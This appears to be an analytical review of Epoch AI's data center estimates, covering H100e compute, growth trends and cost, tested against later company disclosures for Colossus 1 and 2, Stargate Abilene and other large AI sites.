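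The largest revision was to a site that isn't running yet. Epoch AI's *QTS Cedar Rapids* covers a campus in Iowa with a projected IT power of 1,133 MW. On October 30, 2026, Epoch named Meta as the speculative chip owner and cut the projection from 3.67 million to 2.25 million H100e. It had assumed 325,400 Rubin chips, but now assumes 202,000 B300s in the first phase, due at the end of 2026, and 196,800 Rubins in the second, due in late 2027.

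The change of chips explains only about two-thirds of this cut. The old projection works out to 11.3 H100e per Rubin chip and the new one to 8.8, so the team seems to have lowered its estimate of the chip's performance as well. The changelog doesn't mention a lower estimate. For sites opening a year or more from now, chip specifications can be as uncertain as the choice of chip.

### What the measure leaves out

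H100e measures only peak arithmetic performance. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses the unit for lack of a better one, but notes that a chip's usefulness also depends on memory capacity, memory bandwidth and software. For example, it considers the H20 arguably better than the H100 for inference (running a finished model to answer requests), because the H20 has a lot of memory bandwidth despite its low arithmetic performance. To generate text, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory repeatedly, so memory is often the bottleneck. If Wuhu really has 83,600 H20s, its 53,000 H100e probably understates its capacity for inference.

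In November 2026, Epoch AI introduced a separate measure for this, the Inference Performance Index, which also takes account of memory and communication between chips (Li 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). It did so because inference performance can improve much more than raw computing speed does (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). By the new index, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold (Li, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*). The hub still reports H100e, which is better suited to comparing sites for training.

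H100e also measures how much computing a site could do at full speed, but sites don't always run at full speed. Epoch AI estimates that average power consumption is typically 60–80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance. Even power consumption doesn't measure useful work, since a chip draws power while it waits for data.

A site's total does not show how much computing a company can put into one training run. The hub counts nearby buildings as one data center whether or not a network connects them, and the owner may divide the chips among several customers.

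### The seven-month doubling

Epoch AI used the H100e estimates to measure how fast the record for computing capacity at a single data center is growing. It fitted an exponential trend to 10 data points, covering every data center that had held the record since Colossus 1 opened in August 2024. The record grew 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. The clusters dataset had given a doubling time of nine months for the leading systems from 2019 to early 2025.

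The trend is based on only ten points, each with errors in both size and date. To see how much this matters, the team randomly changed the data 1,000 times and refitted the trend each time. It assumed that a record-holder's true capacity is within a factor of 1.3 of the estimate 80% of the time, and its opening date within three months. The middle 90% of the results ranged from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold growth a year, or doubling times of about 10 to 5 months. The older nine-month doubling time is inside that range, so these data don't establish that growth has sped up.

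The factor of 1.3 also looks optimistic. Epoch's error factor for IT power is 1.4, and most computing estimates are based on IT power and have added uncertainty about the chips. The record-holders are better documented than most sites, but only Colossus 1 among them had directly disclosed chips. New Carlisle held the record several times, so a wrong assumption about Amazon's chips would affect several of the points.

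Epoch AI acknowledges that it has probably missed at least one record-holder and could have missed a large site outside the United States. It also expects growth to pause, with no site meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. The pause was already visible in November 2026, when Colossus 2 had 1.1 million H100e, compared with about 1.4 million on the trend line.

Epoch AI expected the record to return to the trend in late 2027 or early 2028 with Cedar Rapids and Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana. When it made that forecast, it projected about 3.5 million H100e for Cedar Rapids. It has since revised that figure to 2.25 million, about half of what the trend implies for November 2027, so the forecast now depends mostly on Hyperion.

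### The cost model

The hub's cost estimates are much simpler. Epoch AI multiplies IT power by $38 billion per gigawatt, of which $26 billion is for servers and networks and $12 billion for the building, land and utilities.

At launch, Epoch AI put the cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. Dividing by 1.14 converts this to $38.6 billion per gigawatt of IT power. Costs haven't fallen since launch. Per gigawatt of total facility power, the cost is typically about $30 billion in both versions of the estimate.

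The team uses the same rate for every site, whatever its chips or opening date, because the price of AI chips per watt has stayed almost flat. The cost figures therefore add no information to the power estimate. When the team cut its estimate of Wuhu's computing capacity by 45%, it recorded no change in the site's current cost. The rate is probably least accurate for companies that design their own chips, such as Google, Amazon and Huawei, since they don't pay Nvidia's prices.

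## Colossus and Stargate Abilene: estimates, later disclosures and revisions

Companies have since published their own figures for xAI's Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 and OpenAI's Stargate Abilene, three of the largest sites in the hub. Epoch AI updates an entry when a company discloses something new, so testing its methods requires comparing the companies' figures with estimates it published before the disclosures, not with the hub's current entries.

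### Colossus 1

xAI started converting a former Electrolux factory in April 2024. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* gives these main steps:

| Date | What changed | H100e | IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2, 2024 | First 100,000 chips running | 100,000 | 139 MW |
| February 17, 2025 | 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s running | 200,000 | 278 MW |
| July 22, 2025 | 30,000 B200s added | 276,000 | 340 MW |
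| September 17, 2025 | Some chillers gone | 209,000 | 268 MW |
| November 7, 2025 | Third substation due to supply power | 276,000 | 340 MW |

The hub's estimate for the 200,000 chips at Colossus in February 2025 is 278 MW of IT power. At a peak PUE (the ratio of facility power to IT power) of 1.4, the whole facility would draw about 390 MW, well above the 300 MW listed in the clusters dataset.

Epoch AI inferred the September 2025 drop from changes in cooling equipment. xAI had removed some air-cooled chillers while it was still adding cooling towers, and Epoch AI seems to have assumed that the remaining equipment couldn't cool every chip. Nothing suggests that xAI removed chips. One day before the image, Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025) described the cluster in *xAI's Colossus 2* as fully operational with about 230,000 chips. They were writing for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that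 sells its own data center estimates. The date the drop ended is also uncertain. An October image still showed construction at the substation and the new towers, and Epoch AI chose November 7 because the substation was supposed to be ready in the fall.

In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to use all of the site's computing capacity, which it described as more than 300 MW and over 220,000 GPUs. Epoch AI's figures of 340 MW and 230,000 chips are consistent with this, but the match is weak evidence for its estimates because both of Anthropic's numbers are lower bounds and Musk had already published a breakdown of the chips. It is also unclear which kind of power Anthropic meant. Epoch AI presumes IT power, but the 298 MW of server power implied by its own estimate matches nearly as well.

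### Colossus 2 and Musk's gigawatt

In November 2025, Epoch AI forecast that Colossus 2 would reach 1 GW of total facility power in February 2026. The forecast in effect accepted xAI's schedule, which was to reach 1 GW within 12 months of starting construction. Land clearing had begun on February 28, 2025.

On January 17, 2026, Musk announced that Colossus 2 was operational and called it the "First Gigawatt training cluster in the world". He said it would grow to 1.5 GW in April. According to Tom's Hardware, Epoch AI replied that satellite images showed only about 350 MW of cooling. Epoch moved its forecast for 1 GW to May. By Epoch's definitions, 350 MW of cooling could support between 250 and 350 MW of IT power at a peak PUE of 1.4.

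SpaceX, which now owns xAI, later disclosed more detailed figures in its S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* matches the phases in the filing to satellite images:

| Phase in the filing | Chips | Power in the filing | Epoch's total IT power | Epoch's date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First cluster | about 110,000 GB200s | about 210 MW | 239 MW | October 19, 2025 |
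| Second cluster | 110,000 GB300s | 220 MW | 490 MW | April 6, 2026 |
| Next expansion | at least 220,000 GB300s | over 400 MW | 946 MW | June 15, 2026 |

The filing calls its figures "compute power", which Epoch AI takes to mean server power. Multiplying by the usual overhead of 1.14 gives the IT power:

- First cluster: 210 MW × 1.14 ≈ 239 MW
- All three phases: (210 + 220 + 400) MW × 1.14 ≈ 946 MW

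If SpaceX meant IT power instead, the three phases would total 830 MW, and the hub's figure would be 14% too high. The evidence for Epoch's reading is mixed. At Abilene, 103 MW of IT power supports 50,000 similar chips, or 2.06 kW per chip. The filing works out to 1.89 kW of IT power per chip if its figures are IT power and 2.15 kW if they are server power, so the Abilene comparison slightly favors Epoch's reading. But Epoch's analysis of the cooling equipment in June suggested that it could support about 850 MW of IT power, closer to 830 than to 946.

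Under either reading, the filing shows that Musk's figure was too high. It describes the third phase as an expansion beyond two clusters totaling 430 MW. Even if that was server power alone, the whole facility would have needed only about 690 MW. In January, when only the first cluster was running according to Epoch's timeline, it would have needed about 335 MW, a third of what Musk announced.

The filing is of limited use for judging how accurate Epoch's methods are, because the hub's present series is built on it and necessarily agrees with it. Epoch AI had earlier listed 110,000 GB200s at the site, but TechSpot reports that this entry cited past statements by Musk along with satellite images. A match between Musk's number and his company's filing doesn't test the satellite analysis. The January cooling estimate does test it, and the estimate was consistent with the filing, since 350 MW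 was enough for the first cluster and part of the second but far too little for a gigawatt.

Two figures for the site's current IT power are in circulation, 946 MW and 1,246 MW. Epoch AI gave the older figure, 946 MW, when the hub covered 96 sites, the number AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* reports for Epoch's update of November 18, 2026. The hub still listed 946 MW on November 27. The early December version, which covers 99 sites, lists 1,246 MW and 1,475,000 H100e, and Epoch AI now ranks the site first on both measures. The increase probably comes from part of the third building, which Epoch AI had expected to be complete in February 2027. The increase puts the record for a single site back on the seven-month trend line about a year earlier than Epoch AI had predicted.

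### Abilene: the right size, the wrong dates

The Abilene campus is the first site of Stargate, a $500 billion project by OpenAI, Oracle and the investment company SoftBank. Crusoe built the campus's eight buildings, Oracle owns the chips, and OpenAI uses them.

Epoch AI had unusually good evidence about the size of each building. Its *Methodology* mentions six sources, some of them direct reports of power capacity and others based on the cooling and chip models. Their figures for total facility power ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch AI chose 147 MW. At a peak PUE of 1.4, that is 105 MW of IT power.

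On September 10, 2026, Oracle told investors that it had delivered six of the eight buildings to the customer, with 618 MW in total. That is 103 MW per building, so Epoch's estimate was 2% too high. This close match is limited evidence of Epoch's accuracy, because Crusoe had already reported the same IT power per building. The spread of the six sources is more informative. At the same PUE, they correspond to 99 to 136 MW of IT power per building, so even the highest was only about a third above Oracle's figure.

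Dating the buildings was harder. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* counts Building 1 as operational from September 26, 2025. Four days later, Crusoe announced that the first phase, which consists of Buildings 1 and 2, was "live". Epoch AI didn't count Building 2 yet because trucks and construction equipment were still around it. It counts that building from December 24, the completion date in a Texas regulatory filing.

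Epoch AI was less cautious with Buildings 3 and 4. Both looked complete in an image from March 24, 2026, and a regulatory filing had Building 4 due by then. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), published on April 17, reported that four buildings were operational, with 0.6 GW of total facility power. On April 22, Oracle posted that 200 MW was operational at Abilene, which matches the IT power of two buildings. The next day, Epoch AI corrected its 0.6 GW figure to 0.3 GW but left in the text its estimate that four of the eight buildings are operational.

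Epoch AI had overstated the site's running capacity by a factor of two, although its figure for each building was nearly exact. Cooling units, generators and a finished roof look the same whether or not the racks inside are running, so the clearest sign in the image was the number of parked cars. Epoch's entry now notes that there were fewer cars next to Buildings 3 and 4 than next to the first two, which suggests that workers were still bringing Buildings 3 and 4 into service.

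Epoch AI's *Changelog* shows that Oracle's post led it to move the date for Buildings 3 and 4 from April 1 to late May, and the date for Buildings 7 and 8 from July to November. Neither new date comes from a disclosure. For Buildings 3 and 4, Epoch AI allowed one more month after Oracle's post, which gave May 23. Oracle's September statement confirms that these two buildings were ready by September 10, but not that they were ready in May.

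Epoch AI estimated when the last two buildings would open by comparison with Building 3. In March 2026, Building 8 looked roughly as Building 3 had in September 2025. Epoch AI reasoned that Building 3 had then taken seven months to become operational, so Building 8 would be ready in early November. The hub has counted both buildings since November 1, which raised the site to 824 MW. But the seven-month figure is based on Building 3 opening in April, and Epoch AI now says it opened on May 23, which would move the estimate for Building 8 to about November 18. The difference no longer matters much in December, but Oracle still hasn't confirmed a quarter of the site's listed capacity.

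### How the gigawatt forecasts turned out

At the hub's launch, Epoch AI named five sites that would likely reach 1 GW of total facility power in 2026. Multiplying the later estimates of IT power by the default peak PUE shows when each did:

| Site | Forecast in November 2025 | Reached, by Epoch's later data |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon New Carlisle | January 2026 | March 23, 2026 |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | June 15, 2026 |
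| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta (then called Fayetteville) | March 2026, borderline | Not by early December |
| Meta Prometheus | May 2026 | Not by early December |
| Stargate Abilene | July 2026 | November 1, 2026 |

Every forecast was too early, by two to four months for the three sites that reached 1 GW. But the dates in the last column are also estimates. The hub records growth in steps, so Colossus 2 could have passed 1 GW at any time after April 6, and Epoch's revised forecast of May may have been right. Six buildings at Abilene total only about 870 MW, so its date depends on the seventh and eighth, which are unconfirmed.

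At least one error came from counting the wrong buildings rather than from a delay. In April 2026, Epoch AI cut its estimate of Prometheus's final capacity from 1.2 million to 1.0 million H100e after an industry expert said that several of the buildings weren't the ones Meta had fitted with AI chips.

Epoch's forecast of computing capacity at Colossus 2 was more accurate. In November 2025, Epoch expected the site to have 1.4 million H100e in 2026, and the hub now lists slightly more.

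The early dates may be partly due to Epoch AI's default assumption that a site first becomes operational 150 days after its roof is complete, or later if cooling or power is still missing. Building 4 at Abilene had its roof by September 26, 2025. If Oracle's 200 MW meant the first two buildings, Building 4 still wasn't running 208 days later. One building isn't enough evidence to replace the rule, but fitting out a building with 50,000 liquid-cooled chips could well take longer than five months.

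Epoch AI also notes that some companies call a site "operational" when it starts drawing power, and others when a computing cluster comes online. Oracle's September statement instead used the phrase "delivered to the customer". Epoch AI takes this to mean that the chips are installed and ready, because Oracle owns the chips and not the building. That reading is reasonable, but if Oracle used the phrase more loosely, Buildings 5 and 6 also started later than the hub lists.

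### The changelog and rewritten dates

The hub's automatic changelog sorts entries into three types. "Newly added" means a site has entered the dataset, "buildout progress" means a site has moved to the next stage of its timeline, and "revisions" are changes to existing information about a site.

Progress entries don't always reflect new observations. On November 1, 2026, Epoch AI logged an increase from 618 to 824 MW at Abilene as buildout progress. Epoch AI had already projected in a June data series that the site would reach full capacity on that date, so the entry reflected the earlier projection rather than a new image or statement.

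That June series also erred in the other direction. It had all four remaining buildings starting on November 1, but Oracle had delivered two of them by September 10.

The hub's revisions can lag well behind the evidence. It raised its estimate for Abilene from 421 to 618 MW on October 28, seven weeks after Oracle's call. Until then, the estimate left out about a third of the capacity Oracle had announced. The timeline now shows 618 MW from September 10, so it does not show the delay.

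Epoch AI rewrites other past dates in the same way. Abilene's timeline now shows two buildings running in April 2026, but at the time the hub listed four. In June, Epoch AI still expected Colossus 2 to reach 1.1 million H100e on July 1; the site's entry now gives June 15. These revisions suit a dataset meant to give the best current account of the past, but anyone who compares the current timeline with company disclosures will overestimate how accurate Epoch AI was. Testing its forecasts requires saved copies of earlier versions. The automatic log helps only in part because it lists old and new values without the reasons for the changes. The handwritten changelog gives reasons but covers far fewer changes.

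### How SemiAnalysis and Cleanview compare

SemiAnalysis's early estimate for Colossus 2 agrees closely with Epoch AI's. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues at SemiAnalysis counted 119 air-cooled chillers by August 22, 2025, and estimated about 200 MW of cooling, enough for roughly 110,000 GB200s. Epoch AI counted 121 chillers on September 8 and also estimated 200 MW. Both estimates are within about 5% of the 210 MW in SpaceX's filing. Because they rely on the same visible equipment, their agreement mostly confirms that the chillers are easy to count and that both organizations assign them similar cooling capacities.

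SemiAnalysis put Colossus 1 at about 300 MW, while Epoch put its IT power at 340 MW. Different definitions of power could explain the gap, since Epoch's figure for the servers alone is 298 MW.

Cleanview, a company that tracks data center projects, measures how much electricity a site can get. Its *Colossus 1 & 2* puts Colossus 1 at about 500 MW, with 300 MW from the grid and 198 MW from gas turbines. Epoch's estimate of 340 MW of IT power is consistent with this figure, since the site would need about 476 MW in total at a peak PUE of 1.4.

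At Colossus 2, Cleanview counted about 59 turbines in mid-May 2026, with a combined capacity of 1.3 GW. Epoch AI's IT power figure for June 15 implies almost exactly 1.3 GW for the whole facility, but its timeline for mid-May still put the site at 490 MW of IT power, or about 690 MW in total. Either the turbines arrived some weeks before the chips they were meant to supply, or the third phase started earlier than Epoch thinks; the turbine count is consistent with both.

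Cleanview also says the site houses roughly 550,000 GPUs, but the three phases in SpaceX's filing add up to 440,000, and the filing is the better source. Cleanview's separate listing for the site gives a capacity of 1,563 MW without specifying whether this is supply, facility power or IT power, so the figure isn't comparable with the hub's numbers.

The sharpest disagreement is about the pace of construction. Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026), in *Elon Is Doing It Again*, defend SpaceX's plans for 2027 against critics who call them impossible. They say that Colossus 2 is adding nearly 2 GW in just under a year and that one new building there took about five months to build. They expect the next, called Gun Range, to take about four months. ServerNews' *Spam и Gun Range* (2026) reports that Musk expects Gun Range and a second new building by the end of 2026.

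They also cite their track record, including their 2025 description of Colossus 2 as the world's first gigawatt data center. By Epoch's estimates, New Carlisle reached a gigawatt first. On March 23, 2026, it had 910 MW of IT power, or about 1.1 GW for the whole facility, while Colossus 2 was still well below a gigawatt.

Fast construction is evidence against assuming long delays, and by early December the hub included about half of the growth that Epoch AI had projected at Colossus 2 for February 2027. But construction times only run until the building is ready, and the chips can start months later, as they did at Abilene. SemiAnalysis itself noted in 2025 that GPUs become operational some time after the data center does. Knuhtsen and colleagues also find that SpaceX controls somewhat less power (over 8 GW) than the data center capacity they expect (more than 9 GW), so some of the new buildings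 may have to wait for electricity.
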